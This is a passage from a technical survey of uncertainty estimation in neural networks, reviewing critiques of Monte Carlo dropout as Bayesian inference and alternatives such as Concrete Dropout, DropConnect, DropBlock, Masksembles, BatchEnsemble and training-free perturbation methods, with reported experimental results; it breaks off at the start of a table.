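Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) made the best-known objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they prove that duplicating the training data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A network trained on 10 coin tosses with 6 heads would show the same spread as one trained on those tosses copied a thousand times. A posterior would be much narrower in the second case, because the copies would count as 10,000 separate observations.

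The proof applies to any architecture and any loss function if the dropout rate is fixed strictly between 0 and 1, the weights exactly minimise the loss averaged over the data and the masks, and the regulariser (the penalty on large weights) does not depend on the number of examples. Copying the whole dataset does not change the average loss, so the same weights still minimise it. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and real training only approximates its conditions. For example, with a fixed number of passes through the data, doubling the dataset also doubles the number of training steps.

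The lemma does not apply to Gal and Ghahramani's derivation because of the third condition. Their weight decay is proportional to 1/N, so copying the data should reduce it. Even with this scaling, the dropout spread can grow while the posterior uncertainty shrinks. In the two-input example, which uses the properly scaled weight decay, doubling the data for the rare input from two examples to four raises its weight from 0.67 to 0.80. The dropout spread rises from 0.20 to 0.24, while the exact posterior standard deviation falls from 0.58 to 0.45.

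Osband and colleagues reach a similar result for a linear network of d units that estimates the mean of a random quantity. With dropout rate p, the standard deviation of its passes divided by their mean is √(p / ((1 − p)d)). For ten units at a rate of 0.1 this is 0.105, as in the first row of the earlier table. The ratio does not depend on the weight decay or the amount of data, so the spread can shrink to zero only if the estimate does too.

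They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on a simple regression task with varying amounts of data. The dropout bands did not narrow as the data increased, but the bands did narrow for a bootstrapped ensemble, in which each network is trained on a different random resample of the data. This illustration covers only one small network, but it goes beyond the lemma by varying the amount of data on a nonlinear network.

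A spread that doesn't shrink as data accumulates does the most harm to an agent that learns by trial and error. Suppose an agent must choose between two slot machines, one of which pays out half the time and the other slightly more often. If it runs one stochastic pass per play and picks the machine with the higher estimate, it will always have some chance of picking the worse one, because a dropout mask can switch off every unit that supports the better one. Its total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of plays, whereas with a posterior that narrows, the loss would grow only with the logarithm of that number.

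Osband and colleagues also tested dropout on a harder task, in which an agent had to cross a grid where only one sequence of moves earned the reward and moves towards it carried a small penalty. Dropout agents failed on large grids, even after the researchers tuned the dropout rate and how often the agent drew a new mask. This limits what one can conclude from Gal and Ghahramani's experiment with the red and green circles, where rewards were easy to find.

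### Risk and uncertainty

Osband had already criticised dropout in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. The 2018 paper corrects one of the earlier paper's derivations and keeps its conclusion. Osband uses "risk" for aleatoric uncertainty and "uncertainty" only for epistemic uncertainty. An agent deciding what to explore needs to know its epistemic uncertainty, because once it knows the odds of a risky option, trying that option again teaches it little.

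The dropout spread measures neither risk nor uncertainty well. In the linear network that estimates a mean, the dropout distribution depends on the data only through their average. A hundred values of exactly 0.5 give the same distribution as fifty zeros and fifty ones, even though the second dataset is far noisier, so the spread does not measure risk. Ten thousand values with the same average would also give the same distribution, so the spread does not measure uncertainty either.

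If the passes are draws from the posterior, the mutual information between them can be read as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of single passes as aleatoric. If they are only draws from a chosen mask distribution, both quantities can still be computed, but they may not measure those two kinds of uncertainty.

### An objective that is infinite as written

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) identifies a mathematical gap in Gal and Ghahramani's original derivation. The KL divergence is defined only if every set of weights that has probability zero under the prior also has probability zero under q. Gal and Ghahramani's prior is a normal distribution, which gives probability zero to any single point, but the dropout distribution q puts all its probability on single points, where a unit's weights are either as trained or all zeros. The divergence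 between the two is therefore undefined.

Gal and Ghahramani had avoided the problem by adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to each point, so that q was a mixture of very narrow bell curves. As the noise shrinks to zero, the divergence grows without limit. They noted that a computer cannot represent noise below a certain size, so in practice the divergent term is a large constant that does not affect training. Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis proposed restricting both distributions to a fine grid of values instead.

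Hron and colleagues strengthen the theoretical basis for the repairs. They prove that both converge to the same limit, the quasi-KL divergence, if a suitable growing quantity is subtracted from the divergence. This quantity does not depend on the trained weights, so the limit has the same gradients as the objective Gal and Ghahramani used. Training therefore proceeds as before, and published dropout networks do not need to change.

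The repair gives up the bound on the marginal likelihood (the probability of the data under the model as a whole) that the objective in standard variational inference provides. People use this bound to choose settings such as the length-scale. Choosing them with the quasi-KL objective instead may favour settings for which q happens to fit well over those that describe the data. Hron and colleagues suggest this as a reason why users of dropout usually have to find these settings by trial on validation data.

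They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence approximates the posterior well. It gives a sensible answer in one case they could solve exactly, where the target is a normal distribution in many dimensions and q must lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The best q then lies along the directions in which the target varies most, which is the solution given by principal component analysis. That case has no on/off masks, so it provides little evidence about dropout.

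A more serious criticism applies to Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random noise instead of switching them off. In one well-known version, the prior generally does not produce a valid posterior. This criticism does not apply to on/off masks with a normal prior.

### A thousand functions, none of them true

Medical imaging researchers object to where the dropout distribution puts its probability. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) built a small problem with a known answer. The true function is a sum of ten evenly spaced bumps, called basis functions, whose heights they drew from a standard normal distribution. The observations are points on this function plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted model uses the same ten basis functions, so it can represent the true function exactly, and its exact posterior is a normal distribution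 with a known formula.

Dropout fits one list of ten heights and switches each on or off, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible functions. None of them is the true function, so Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the dropout approximation gives the true model zero probability, unlike the normal approximations they compared it with.

The comparison is weaker evidence against dropout than it seems. A normal distribution also gives zero probability to any exact list of ten heights, and the positive figures reported for it are probability densities. The divergence of the exact posterior from the approximation is infinite for dropout and between 0.8 and 4.2 for the various normal distributions. But it would be infinite for any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble whose members all lie close to the truth. An infinite divergence therefore shows that the approximation consists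 of separate points, but it doesn't show that those points are in bad places.

The main problem is where the 1,024 functions lie. One has all ten bumps at their fitted heights, and every other one is the same function with some bumps missing. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a pass has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of keeping all ten. The other 65% of passes lack at least one bump, no matter how many observations support it. The exact posterior, by contrast, has a single peak that narrows around the true heights as observations accumulate.

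Two clusters in a histogram of passes may mean only that an influential unit was on in some passes and off in others, not that the problem has two plausible answers. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the linear unit with one contribution of 1.0 gives 1.11 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest. Gal and Ghahramani described their q as highly multimodal, with many separate peaks, but Le Folgoc and colleagues object that the peaks are an artefact of the design. Dropout produces them even when the true posterior has only one peak. When the posterior has two, dropout cannot place its own peaks to match, because a single list of weights determines all their positions.

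### Masks that the data never update

Le Folgoc and colleagues instead interpret dropout as replacing the original Bayesian model with a different one, rather than approximating it. In the new model every weight has an on/off switch, and the prior gives each switch some chance of being off. A full Bayesian treatment would use the data to update beliefs about both the weights and the switches. MC dropout fits a single value for each weight and keeps drawing the switches from their prior, without using the data to update beliefs about them.

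An earlier paper had treated the same feature as a deliberate assumption. Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt (2015), in *Bayesian Dropout*, start from a general rule for updating beliefs, which includes Bayes' rule as a special case and also allows other constraints. They add the constraint that the data must not influence the distribution of the masks. The updated belief about the weights θ is then proportional to

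prior(θ) · exp( average over masks of log P(D | θ with that mask) )

If the only possible mask keeps everything, this is the ordinary posterior. Otherwise the logarithm penalises any θ that fails badly under even one mask, which favours weights that still work with parts missing. Herlau and colleagues point out that learning the masks would defeat this purpose, because the model would learn to drop whichever units best suited each observation, and the remaining units could depend on one another again.

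There is a coherent theory in which dropout masks stay fixed, but it is a theory of robust weights. It gives a reason to train with dropout, but not to interpret the variation between masks as the remaining uncertainty about the weights, since in this theory the masks carry no information from the data. MC dropout also departs from the theory by keeping only one θ instead of the whole distribution that the formula describes.

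The bootstrap offers a looser justification. Training on resampled data shows how much a prediction depends on which examples were available, and *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* treats a dropout mask as an implicit form of resampling. The paper acknowledges that switching units off after training does not reproduce training on different subsets. Each bootstrap network has adapted to its own subset, whereas the thinned networks in MC dropout all share weights from a single training run. The paper's claim that dropout uncertainty is often well calibrated conflicts with Gal and Ghahramani's warning that it is not.

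### Learning the rate from the data

If a fixed dropout rate is the problem, one remedy is to learn the rate from the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept much of the criticism and call a fixed rate a "degeneracy", because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. Their method makes the dropout masks slightly smooth so that ordinary training can adjust each layer's rate along with the weights.

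The rate needs a term of its own in the objective. For one layer with K units, the KL divergence is approximately

(l²(1 − p)/2) ‖M‖² − K · H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Gal and Ghahramani could leave out the entropy term because it is constant when the dropout rate p is fixed. The entropy H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so minimising the divergence pushes the rate towards 0.5. The full objective divides this effect by the number of examples. For a layer of 1,024 units, the entropy term lowers the divergence by about 377 more at a rate of 0.5 than at 0.1. That difference is 38 per example with 10 examples, but only 0.04 with 10,000. As the data increase, fitting them matters more than the entropy term, and the rate falls towards zero.

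Gal and colleagues tested this on data from the line y = 2x + 8 with added noise of standard deviation 1. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on datasets of 10 to 10,000 points, repeating each run three times. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the data increased, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1.

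The spread changes in the right direction, and the lemma does not apply because its proof requires a fixed dropout rate. The size of the change is less convincing. An exact Bayesian fit of a straight line, which has two unknowns, would have a spread about 30 times smaller with 10,000 points than with 10. In a linear unit with unchanged contributions, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the spread, and lowering it to 0.4 reduces it by 18%. Any larger fall has to come from changes in the weights. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learned rates improve the approximation as data accumulate, but note that the method does not guarantee how fast this happens or how close the result is to exact inference.

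Learning one rate per layer also does not solve the two-input example. Both inputs share the rate, so lowering it shrinks both spreads in the same proportion, and the input seen twice still has the smaller spread. A separate rate for each input could in principle reverse the order.

### Does a monitor need a posterior?

A monitor that flags a fixed share of predictions uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves its AUROC unchanged and raises a threshold set for 5% false alarms on validation data by the same factor. The result on duplicated data is therefore not an objection to such a monitor, because a spread that is too wide everywhere still puts the predictions in the same order. Nor is the undefined divergence, because the passes produce the same outputs whichever divergence is used to justify them.

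The absolute size of the spread matters in other uses. An agent that uses the spread to guide exploration has to stop exploring once it has learned enough. An error bar that adds the variance of the passes to the noise variance is wrong if either is on the wrong scale. A threshold copied from one network to another may be too strict or too lax if their dropout rates differ, even if both networks have learned the same amount. The criticisms apply in full to these uses, and a developer would at least have to rescale the spread against held-out data.

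The two-input example is the more serious warning for ranking, because dropout puts its inputs in the wrong order. But the formula for the linear unit suggests why ranking by spread could often be useful. The spread is large when a prediction depends on a few units or on strong contributions that oppose one another, and a network plausibly makes more mistakes on such inputs. Whether it does is a question about networks and data, and the answer doesn't depend on the Bayesian derivation.

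Some benefits of MC dropout appear without an accurate posterior. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) compares three image networks on three datasets, and MC dropout had a lower calibration error than the ordinary network in seven of the nine cases. This doesn't show that the spread ranks errors well, because averaging over passes can improve the probabilities even if the spread is a poor guide to errors. Testing the ranking requires counting the errors among the predictions that the spread flags.

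## What else can be varied in a network trained for it?

MC dropout switches off individual units, but the same procedure works with other random alterations if the network is also trained with them. Researchers have varied individual weights, patches of feature maps, whole layers and batch statistics. Other methods store a few fixed alterations, so that one network contains a small ensemble. Most of these proposals respond to the complaint that the passes of MC dropout are too similar.

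### Why the passes should differ

Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, treat the passes as members of an ensemble and apply a result from 1995. For squared error,

error of the average = average error of the members − average ambiguity

where a member's ambiguity is the squared distance between its output and the ensemble's average. Suppose the correct output is 1 and two passes give 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13 on average. The mean output is 0.7, with a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the ambiguity, since each pass lies 0.2 from the mean. Two identical passes would gain nothing from averaging.

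Zhang and colleagues derive a similar result for calibration: more disagreement lowers the calibration error if the members stay equally accurate. That condition is hard to meet with ordinary dropout, because raising the rate makes the passes differ more but also makes each one less accurate. The derivation also covers only the averaged probabilities, so it doesn't show that the members disagree most on wrong answers, which a monitor requires.

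### Single weights

DropConnect, a training method from 2013, switches off the connections between units instead of the units. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, it draws a separate on/off value for each of the 10,000 weights, while dropout on the same inputs draws only 100 values. Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks*, kept DropConnect on at test time and extended Gal and Ghahramani's derivation to it. Like MC dropout, their method needs one set of weights and several passes.

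Dropout and DropConnect are equivalent for a single linear unit, because each input reaches it through exactly one weight. With several units, dropout removes an input from every unit in the next layer, whereas DropConnect removes a different selection of inputs from each. If an output averages 100 identical linear units, dropout shifts them all together, so the average varies as much as any one of them. DropConnect shifts them independently, which makes the standard deviation of the average a tenth as large.

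MC-DropConnect needed fewer passes than MC dropout, possibly because each pass was less noisy. On CIFAR-10, it had to average only two passes to get a clearly lower error than the ordinary network, while MC dropout had to average six. MC-DropConnect came within one standard deviation of its lowest error after 18 passes, compared with 54 for MC dropout.

Mobiny and colleagues used a rate of 0.5 for both MC-DropConnect and MC dropout. With 100 passes, MC-DropConnect had an error of 0.57% on MNIST and 10.15% on CIFAR-10, against 0.77% and 10.57% for MC dropout. They tested mutual information as the uncertainty score by moving a threshold in even steps from the lowest score in the test set to the highest and averaging the share of errors above it. MC-DropConnect did better on MNIST (41.7% against 31.2%) and slightly better on CIFAR-10 (40.3% against 38.2%). When the networks labeled every pixel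 of an image, MC-DropConnect did better on two sets of street scenes but worse on organs in CT scans (6.7% against 10.8%).

This average depends on the scores' distribution as well as their order. A single extreme score stretches the range of thresholds and lowers the average, even if the other predictions keep the same ranking. The results therefore don't establish that DropConnect ranks errors better. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) includes DropConnect in a benchmark of uncertainty methods, where an ordinary single network was "highly competitive" when used to choose which ImageNet predictions to reject.

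### Patches, channels and whole layers

A convolutional network represents an image as feature maps, grids of values that each show where one filter's pattern occurs. Neighbouring positions in a feature map hold much the same information, so dropping one of them has little effect on the information that reaches the next layer.

Suppose 49 positions in a 7 × 7 square each contribute 1/49 to an output of 1. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the formula for a linear unit gives a standard deviation of 0.048 when the positions are dropped independently. Dropping the whole square at once with the same probability gives 0.333, seven times as much.

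DropBlock picks random centre points in a feature map, sets a square around each to zero and rescales the rest. With 7×7 squares, one centre can remove 49 positions, so dropping about 10% of the map requires choosing only about 0.2% of positions as centres. A related method drops whole channels, where a channel is the complete feature map of one filter.

Stochastic depth randomly drops whole layers or groups of layers. It requires a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input: y = x + F(x). If a block is off, x passes through unchanged, so the network still works. The original method dropped blocks only in training, but Zhang and colleagues also dropped them at test time. The exceptions were the blocks that shrink the image, which they dropped in training but kept at test time because dropping them there harmed the uncertainty estimates. Skipping a block saves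 its computation, and at a drop rate of 0.3 training was about 30% faster than with the other methods.

They compared these alterations with MC dropout and with deep ensembles of five networks. The table gives their results for a 152-layer network on CIFAR-100. The accuracy and calibration figures come from 30 passes at each method's best rate. The agreement figures come from five passes at a rate of 0.1. Agreement is 1 if the members are always right and wrong on the same images.

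| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.6% | 0.157 | – |
| MC dropout | 74.7% | 0.093 | 0.79 |
| Patches | 75.4% | 0.055 | 0.71 |
| Channels | 75.4% | 0.036 | 0.69 |
| Layers | 76.2% | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.4% | 0.050 | 0.66 |

Dropping larger pieces made the predictions differ more between passes and improved calibration, as the theory predicts. The benefit depended on the task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, MC dropout had a calibration error of 0.010, compared with 0.005 to 0.011 for the other alterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network could use a dropout rate of 0.35 because this task is easier, and that this rate was high enough to make even ordinary dropout passes differ.

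Calibration is only indirect evidence of how well a monitor ranks errors. Active learning, where a network's uncertainty determines which images people label next, tests the uncertainty score more directly. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added the 1,000 most uncertain images at a time until they had 10,000. Accuracy improved by 21.1% with MC dropout and by 25.7% with dropped channels. The difference could come from better choices of images or from a network that learns more from the same number of images.

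### DropBlock in object detectors

In *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection*, Deepshikha, Srijith and colleagues (2021) applied DropBlock to YOLO, a family of networks that find and classify all the objects in an image in one pass. They used it both in training and at test time, placing it near the end of the network because dropping blocks in early layers sharply reduced performance. Blocks of 7 × 7 and a drop probability of 0.1 worked best. Some of their detectors were Gaussian versions of YOLO, which also predict a variance for each bounding-box coordinate.

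In the first of two main tests, they trained detectors on Pascal VOC, a photograph collection with 20 object classes, and measured the average entropy of the detectors' predictions on COCO, a larger collection with 91. They wanted high entropy, to reflect the unfamiliar objects. In the second, they trained detectors on COCO and measured detection accuracy by mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

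| | No dropping | MC dropout | MC DropBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, YOLOv4 | 0.402 | 0.433 | 0.453 |
| Entropy, YOLOv5 | 0.315 | 0.350 | 0.390 |
| Entropy, Gaussian YOLOv4 | 0.397 | 0.428 | 0.443 |
| Entropy, Gaussian YOLOv5 | 0.315 | 0.351 | 0.355 |
| Accuracy, YOLOv4 | 0.643 | 0.628 | 0.648 |
| Accuracy, YOLOv5 | 0.690 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| Accuracy, Gaussian YOLOv4 | 0.663 | 0.640 | 0.671 |
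| Accuracy, Gaussian YOLOv5 | 0.711 | 0.676 | 0.723 |

MC dropout reduced the accuracy of all four detectors, while MC DropBlock increased it. The improvement came from training, because using DropBlock only in training increased accuracy slightly more (to 0.652 for YOLOv4 and 0.705 for YOLOv5). Sampling at test time, which provides the uncertainty estimate, therefore reduced accuracy slightly.

The entropy results are weak evidence that the estimate is useful. All 20 Pascal VOC classes also occur in COCO, so many of the test objects were familiar and a good detector should have been confident about them. Deepshikha and colleagues also don't compare entropy on COCO with entropy on Pascal VOC images. A detector that became less certain about everything would raise its average entropy without getting better at telling familiar objects from unfamiliar ones, or right answers from wrong ones.

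### Batch statistics

Monte Carlo batch normalisation, which Teye, Azizpour and Smith proposed in 2018, varies the normalisation statistics and needs no masks. During training, batch normalisation makes the output for an image depend slightly on the rest of its batch, and the method reproduces this variation at test time. Before each pass, it draws a random batch of training images, computes their means and variances, and uses these to normalise the new input. If the whole network were left in training mode by mistake, the statistics would come from whichever inputs arrived together instead of from training images.

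The method is attractive because many networks already contain batch normalisation and no dropout. It needs several passes per input, plus either access to the training data or a stored set of statistics for each pass. Batch size controls the amount of variation, much as the dropout rate does in MC dropout. The mean of n independent values with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which is 0.18σ for a batch of 32 and 0.04σ for a batch of 512. A developer who trains with large batches for speed would therefore get much smaller differences between passes.

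### A small set of fixed masks

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) attributes the similarity of dropout passes partly to overlap between masks and partly to drawing a new mask at every training step. With a dropout rate of 0.1, two random masks share 82% of the units kept by at least one of them. Because the masks keep changing during training, each unit has to work with every possible combination of other units, which pushes all the thinned networks towards the same behaviour.

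Masksembles instead creates N masks before training and keeps them. Each training example uses one of the masks, chosen at random, and at test time the network runs once with each. Three numbers define the masks: how many there are (N), how many units each leaves on (M), and a scale S that controls their overlap. The algorithm starts with N lists of M × S zeros, changes M randomly chosen entries in each list to 1, and removes any position that is 0 in all of them. On average,

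overlap ≈ 1 / (2S − 1)

layer size = M × S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^N]

where overlap is the number of units that two masks share, divided by the number that at least one of them leaves on. The table shows what happens with four masks of 100 units each.

| Scale S | Units two members share | Overlap | Units in the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.33 | 188 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.20 | 241 |
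| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 344 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 400 |

At S = 1 all the masks are identical, so there is only one network. As S grows, the members share fewer units, and at the limit the layer consists of four separate groups of 100, as in an ensemble. Increasing the number of masks instead of S leads to MC dropout. With an unlimited number of masks, none recurs, and the dropout rate is 1 − 1/S. At S = 2 the rate is 0.5, and two random dropout masks overlap by 0.33, as in the table. The two methods then differ only in that Masksembles trains the same few combinations of units repeatedly.

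Durasov and colleagues compared Masksembles, an ensemble and MC dropout on CIFAR-10, using four members or passes for each. A Masksembles network 2.3 times the ordinary size matched an ensemble four times the ordinary size. Both had an accuracy of 92% and an AUROC of 0.94 for separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, but Masksembles trained in 16 minutes and the ensemble in 40. MC dropout had an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.92. All three had a calibration error of 0.01. MC dropout used only four passes and a smaller network, however, and more passes would have required no further training, whereas Masksembles can't add members after training.

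Hasan, Khosravi and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation*, use a simpler version. They draw and store a fixed number of ordinary dropout masks for each layer, without controlling how much the masks overlap. In every pass they pick one at random for each layer independently, so two layers with 10 masks each give 100 possible networks. A layer of 100 units has about 10^30 possible masks, so training with ordinary dropout can use only a tiny fraction of them, whereas training with a short stored list uses every mask many times.

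Hasan and colleagues tested controlled dropout on two artificial sets of points and on MNIST. The predictions it flagged were usually more likely to be wrong than those flagged by MC dropout. But at a given threshold, it caught fewer of the errors on MNIST and on the artificial set whose points lie in circles. On MNIST, more of its wrong answers had low entropy. They say a different threshold can make up for this, and at one matched setting controlled dropout did catch slightly more errors. Settling the point would require a comparison across all thresholds, such as AUROC.

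Running every fixed mask once is useful for a monitor because the same input always gets the same score. With random masks, a borderline case may pass on one run and fail on the next. But with only four members, the variation ratio can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so many predictions tie, and a developer may be unable to find a threshold with the desired rate of false alarms.

### Scaling vectors on shared weights

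BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, gives its members the same units and almost the same weights. Each layer has one shared weight matrix W, and member i has two short lists of learned numbers, r_i and s_i. The member multiplies the layer's inputs by s_i, applies W, and multiplies the results by r_i:

W_i x = W(s_i ∘ x) ∘ r_i

BatchEnsemble was designed to need little more memory than a single network. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks would need 4,000,000 weights. BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000, which is 1,000,000 shared weights plus 2,000 numbers for each member. As with MC dropout, all the members can run together in one batch.

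The scaling vectors restrict how far members can differ. The ratio between two members' values for a weight is always the product of one factor for the weight's input and one for its output. In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, if one member has twice another's value for the first weight and the same values for the second and third, its fourth must be half the other's. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part of those available to separate networks. This is true of any ensemble with shared weights, so it is not a strong objection by itself, but the paper also found that trained members gave almost identical predictions.

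### Several networks inside one

MIMO (multi-input multi-output), proposed by Havasi and colleagues in 2020, trains one network to process several unrelated images at once. With three members, the input is a stack of three images, and the network has three sets of outputs, each trained to classify its own image. Because the other two images don't help with this, the network learns three largely separate paths through the same layers. At test time, the input is three copies of one image, and the outputs are three predictions for it. This takes a single pass and requires slightly larger first and last layers. The paths must divide the network's units among them, so the method depends on spare capacity.

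Packed-Ensembles, introduced by Laurent and colleagues in 2022, separates the members completely by dividing each layer into groups with no connections between them. Grouping removes weights, so the layers can be wider without exceeding the original number. For example, a standard layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. A layer with 128 channels split into four groups of 32 has the same number, 4 × 9 × 32 × 32 = 36,864. The four members share none of these weights, but each has only a quarter as many as the standard layer.

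### The price of sharing

Members that share more weights require less storage and less computation to train, but they tend to disagree less. Training adjusts a shared weight to suit every member that uses it, so a mistake in that weight can appear in all of them. Separately trained networks can learn different solutions. If one has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, another may not have, and their disagreement can reveal the mistake.

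If the total size is fixed, reducing the overlap between members leaves each with fewer units. Durasov and colleagues tested Masksembles networks of ordinary size on ImageNet. Reducing the overlap from 0.7 to 0.2 lowered the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.02 but also lowered accuracy from 72% to 70%. Four full networks had the same calibration error and 74% accuracy, but took 200 hours to train, compared with 70 for a Masksembles network.

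Randomly altering a network can make its passes disagree even when they share all their weights. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, passes with dropped layers had an agreement of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for separately trained networks. Unlike those networks, the passes differ in which parts are missing, not in what they learned. Their disagreement can still help a monitor if wrong answers depend more on the missing parts than right answers do. Otherwise, more disagreement only adds false alarms.

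## Can a finished network be perturbed without retraining?

Masksembles, BatchEnsemble and the other methods of the previous section require training a network with its alterations in place. A developer who has downloaded a finished network may lack the data or computing power for that. Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019) add in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* that networks compressed after training, for example by removing some of their weights, are poorly suited to retraining. Developers can instead perturb the finished network at test time, for example by injecting dropout, and use the spread of its outputs as the uncertainty score. Researchers have since done the same with language models by adding internal noise or masking attention heads, but the early evidence comes from image and regression networks.

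Training did not prepare the network for such changes, so a large spread in its outputs can result from damage by the perturbation rather than weak evidence for its answer.

### Sensitivity as a stand-in for uncertainty

The argument for these methods is the same as for ranking by the spread of MC dropout. An answer that depends on only a few units changes easily when those units are disturbed, and it is plausibly wrong more often.

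*CUPID* (2026) gives a reason to expect a trained network to be more sensitive to small weight changes on unfamiliar inputs. Training adjusts the weights until such changes no longer reduce the error on the training examples. The changes therefore have almost no effect near those examples, but they can have a larger effect elsewhere. The argument does not cover errors on familiar inputs.

For networks that predict a quantity, Mi and colleagues offer an inequality that links variance to error:

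P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ V / (t − C)², for t greater than C

Z is the output of a perturbed pass, Y is the true value, V is the variance of the passes, and C is the distance between their average and Y. Suppose the true depth of a scene is 10 metres and a network's passes average 14 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Then V is 0.01 and C is 4. The inequality guarantees that at most 1% of passes are wrong by 5 metres or more, but it gives no limit for errors of 4 metres or less. A small variance therefore rules out large errors only when C is small, and C is roughly the error that the monitor is supposed to detect. Mi and colleagues use V alone because C is unknown in practice, so only experiments can show whether the score works.

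### Wrong answers that stay put

For classifiers, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, work out exactly what a changed label implies. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the two largest logits in the ordinary pass, and let ‖Δ‖ be the length of the change that a perturbation makes to the list of logits. If the label changes, then

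γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the margin is 2, so the label can change only if the logits move by at least 1.41. They move that far when the top one falls by 1 and the next rises by 1. Kalita and Singh perturbed images instead of networks, but their proof uses only the logits before and after the perturbation, so it also covers internal perturbations.

A perturbation changes the predicted label because the margin was small or because the logits moved a long way. The unperturbed forward pass already gives the margin, so perturbing the network adds information about errors only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right answers with the same margin.

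In Kalita and Singh's experiments on clean images, the size of the movement predicted errors among images with similar margins with an AUROC of 0.515, which is almost chance. The share of six mild perturbations (such as slight blur, noise or extra brightness) that left the label unchanged had an average AUROC of 0.700 across four image networks on four datasets, compared with 0.876 for maximum softmax probability. An internal perturbation could separate right from wrong answers better than these image changes did, but it has to pass the same test.

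Their results on retinal scans show how stable wrong answers can be. One network classified 63% of the scans correctly, yet 91% of its labels stayed the same under the average perturbation. One of the six perturbations, a two-degree rotation, left these small images unchanged. Under the other five, wrong labels would have stayed the same about 72% of the time even if no correct label had changed.

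Sensitivity did help when the softmax output itself was corrupted. Under a weak attack, a score combining label stability with changes in confidence separated adversarial images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance.

A network's output can also be more sensitive to perturbation on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the weights of trained classifiers and measured how far the average output of seven or nine noisy copies moved from the original output. The output moved further for inputs from the training classes than for inputs from other classes, so they treated a small shift as the sign of an unfamiliar input. A monitor that made the usual assumption, that a large shift signals an unfamiliar input, would have flagged the familiar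 inputs and accepted the others.

On two of that study's three datasets, the standard deviation of the noise was two and four times that of the layer's own weights, so the noise could overwhelm much of what the network had learned. The study scored each input by how far the average output of the noisy copies moved from the original output, not by how much the copies disagreed. Copies that disagree widely can still have an average close to the original output if their changes cancel out, which is what Zhao and colleagues expect for unfamiliar inputs. Their result therefore doesn't show that the copies would disagree less on such inputs, but it does show that a developer should check on real examples whether high or low scores indicate unfamiliar inputs before setting a threshold.

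### Noise and dropout in the middle of a network

Mi and colleagues studied dense regression, where a network predicts a number for every pixel. Such networks have no softmax output to serve as a free confidence score. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network and run the input as far as that layer.
2. Add random noise with a mean of zero to the layer's values, or switch some of them off at random, and run the rest of the network on the result.
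3. Repeat step 2 with fresh noise or a fresh mask.
4. Use the variance of the outputs at each pixel as the score, and keep the output of the unaltered network as the prediction.

Because of step 4, the perturbation cannot make the predictions worse. The layers before the chosen one also need to run only once per input.

A third version needs no access to the network's internals. It flips or rotates the input image, runs the network, undoes the change on the output, and takes the variance across the outputs for the different versions of the image. The transformation must suit the task. Mi and colleagues used up to eight combinations of flips and quarter turns for sharpening images, but only a left-right flip for estimating depth, since a network that has learned that floors are at the bottom would do badly on a room turned on its side.

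They tested all three on super-resolution, which reconstructs a detailed image from a coarse one, and on estimating depth from a single photograph. For super-resolution they used two published networks, SRGAN and SRResNet, on a benchmark of 14 images. For depth they used a network with public weights but no public training code, on indoor photographs from the NYU Depth collection. The table gives the correlation between variance and absolute error, first across whole images and then across individual pixels. MC dropout here uses the average of its passes as the prediction.

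| | SRGAN, images | SRGAN, pixels | SRResNet, images | SRResNet, pixels | Depth, images | Depth, pixels |
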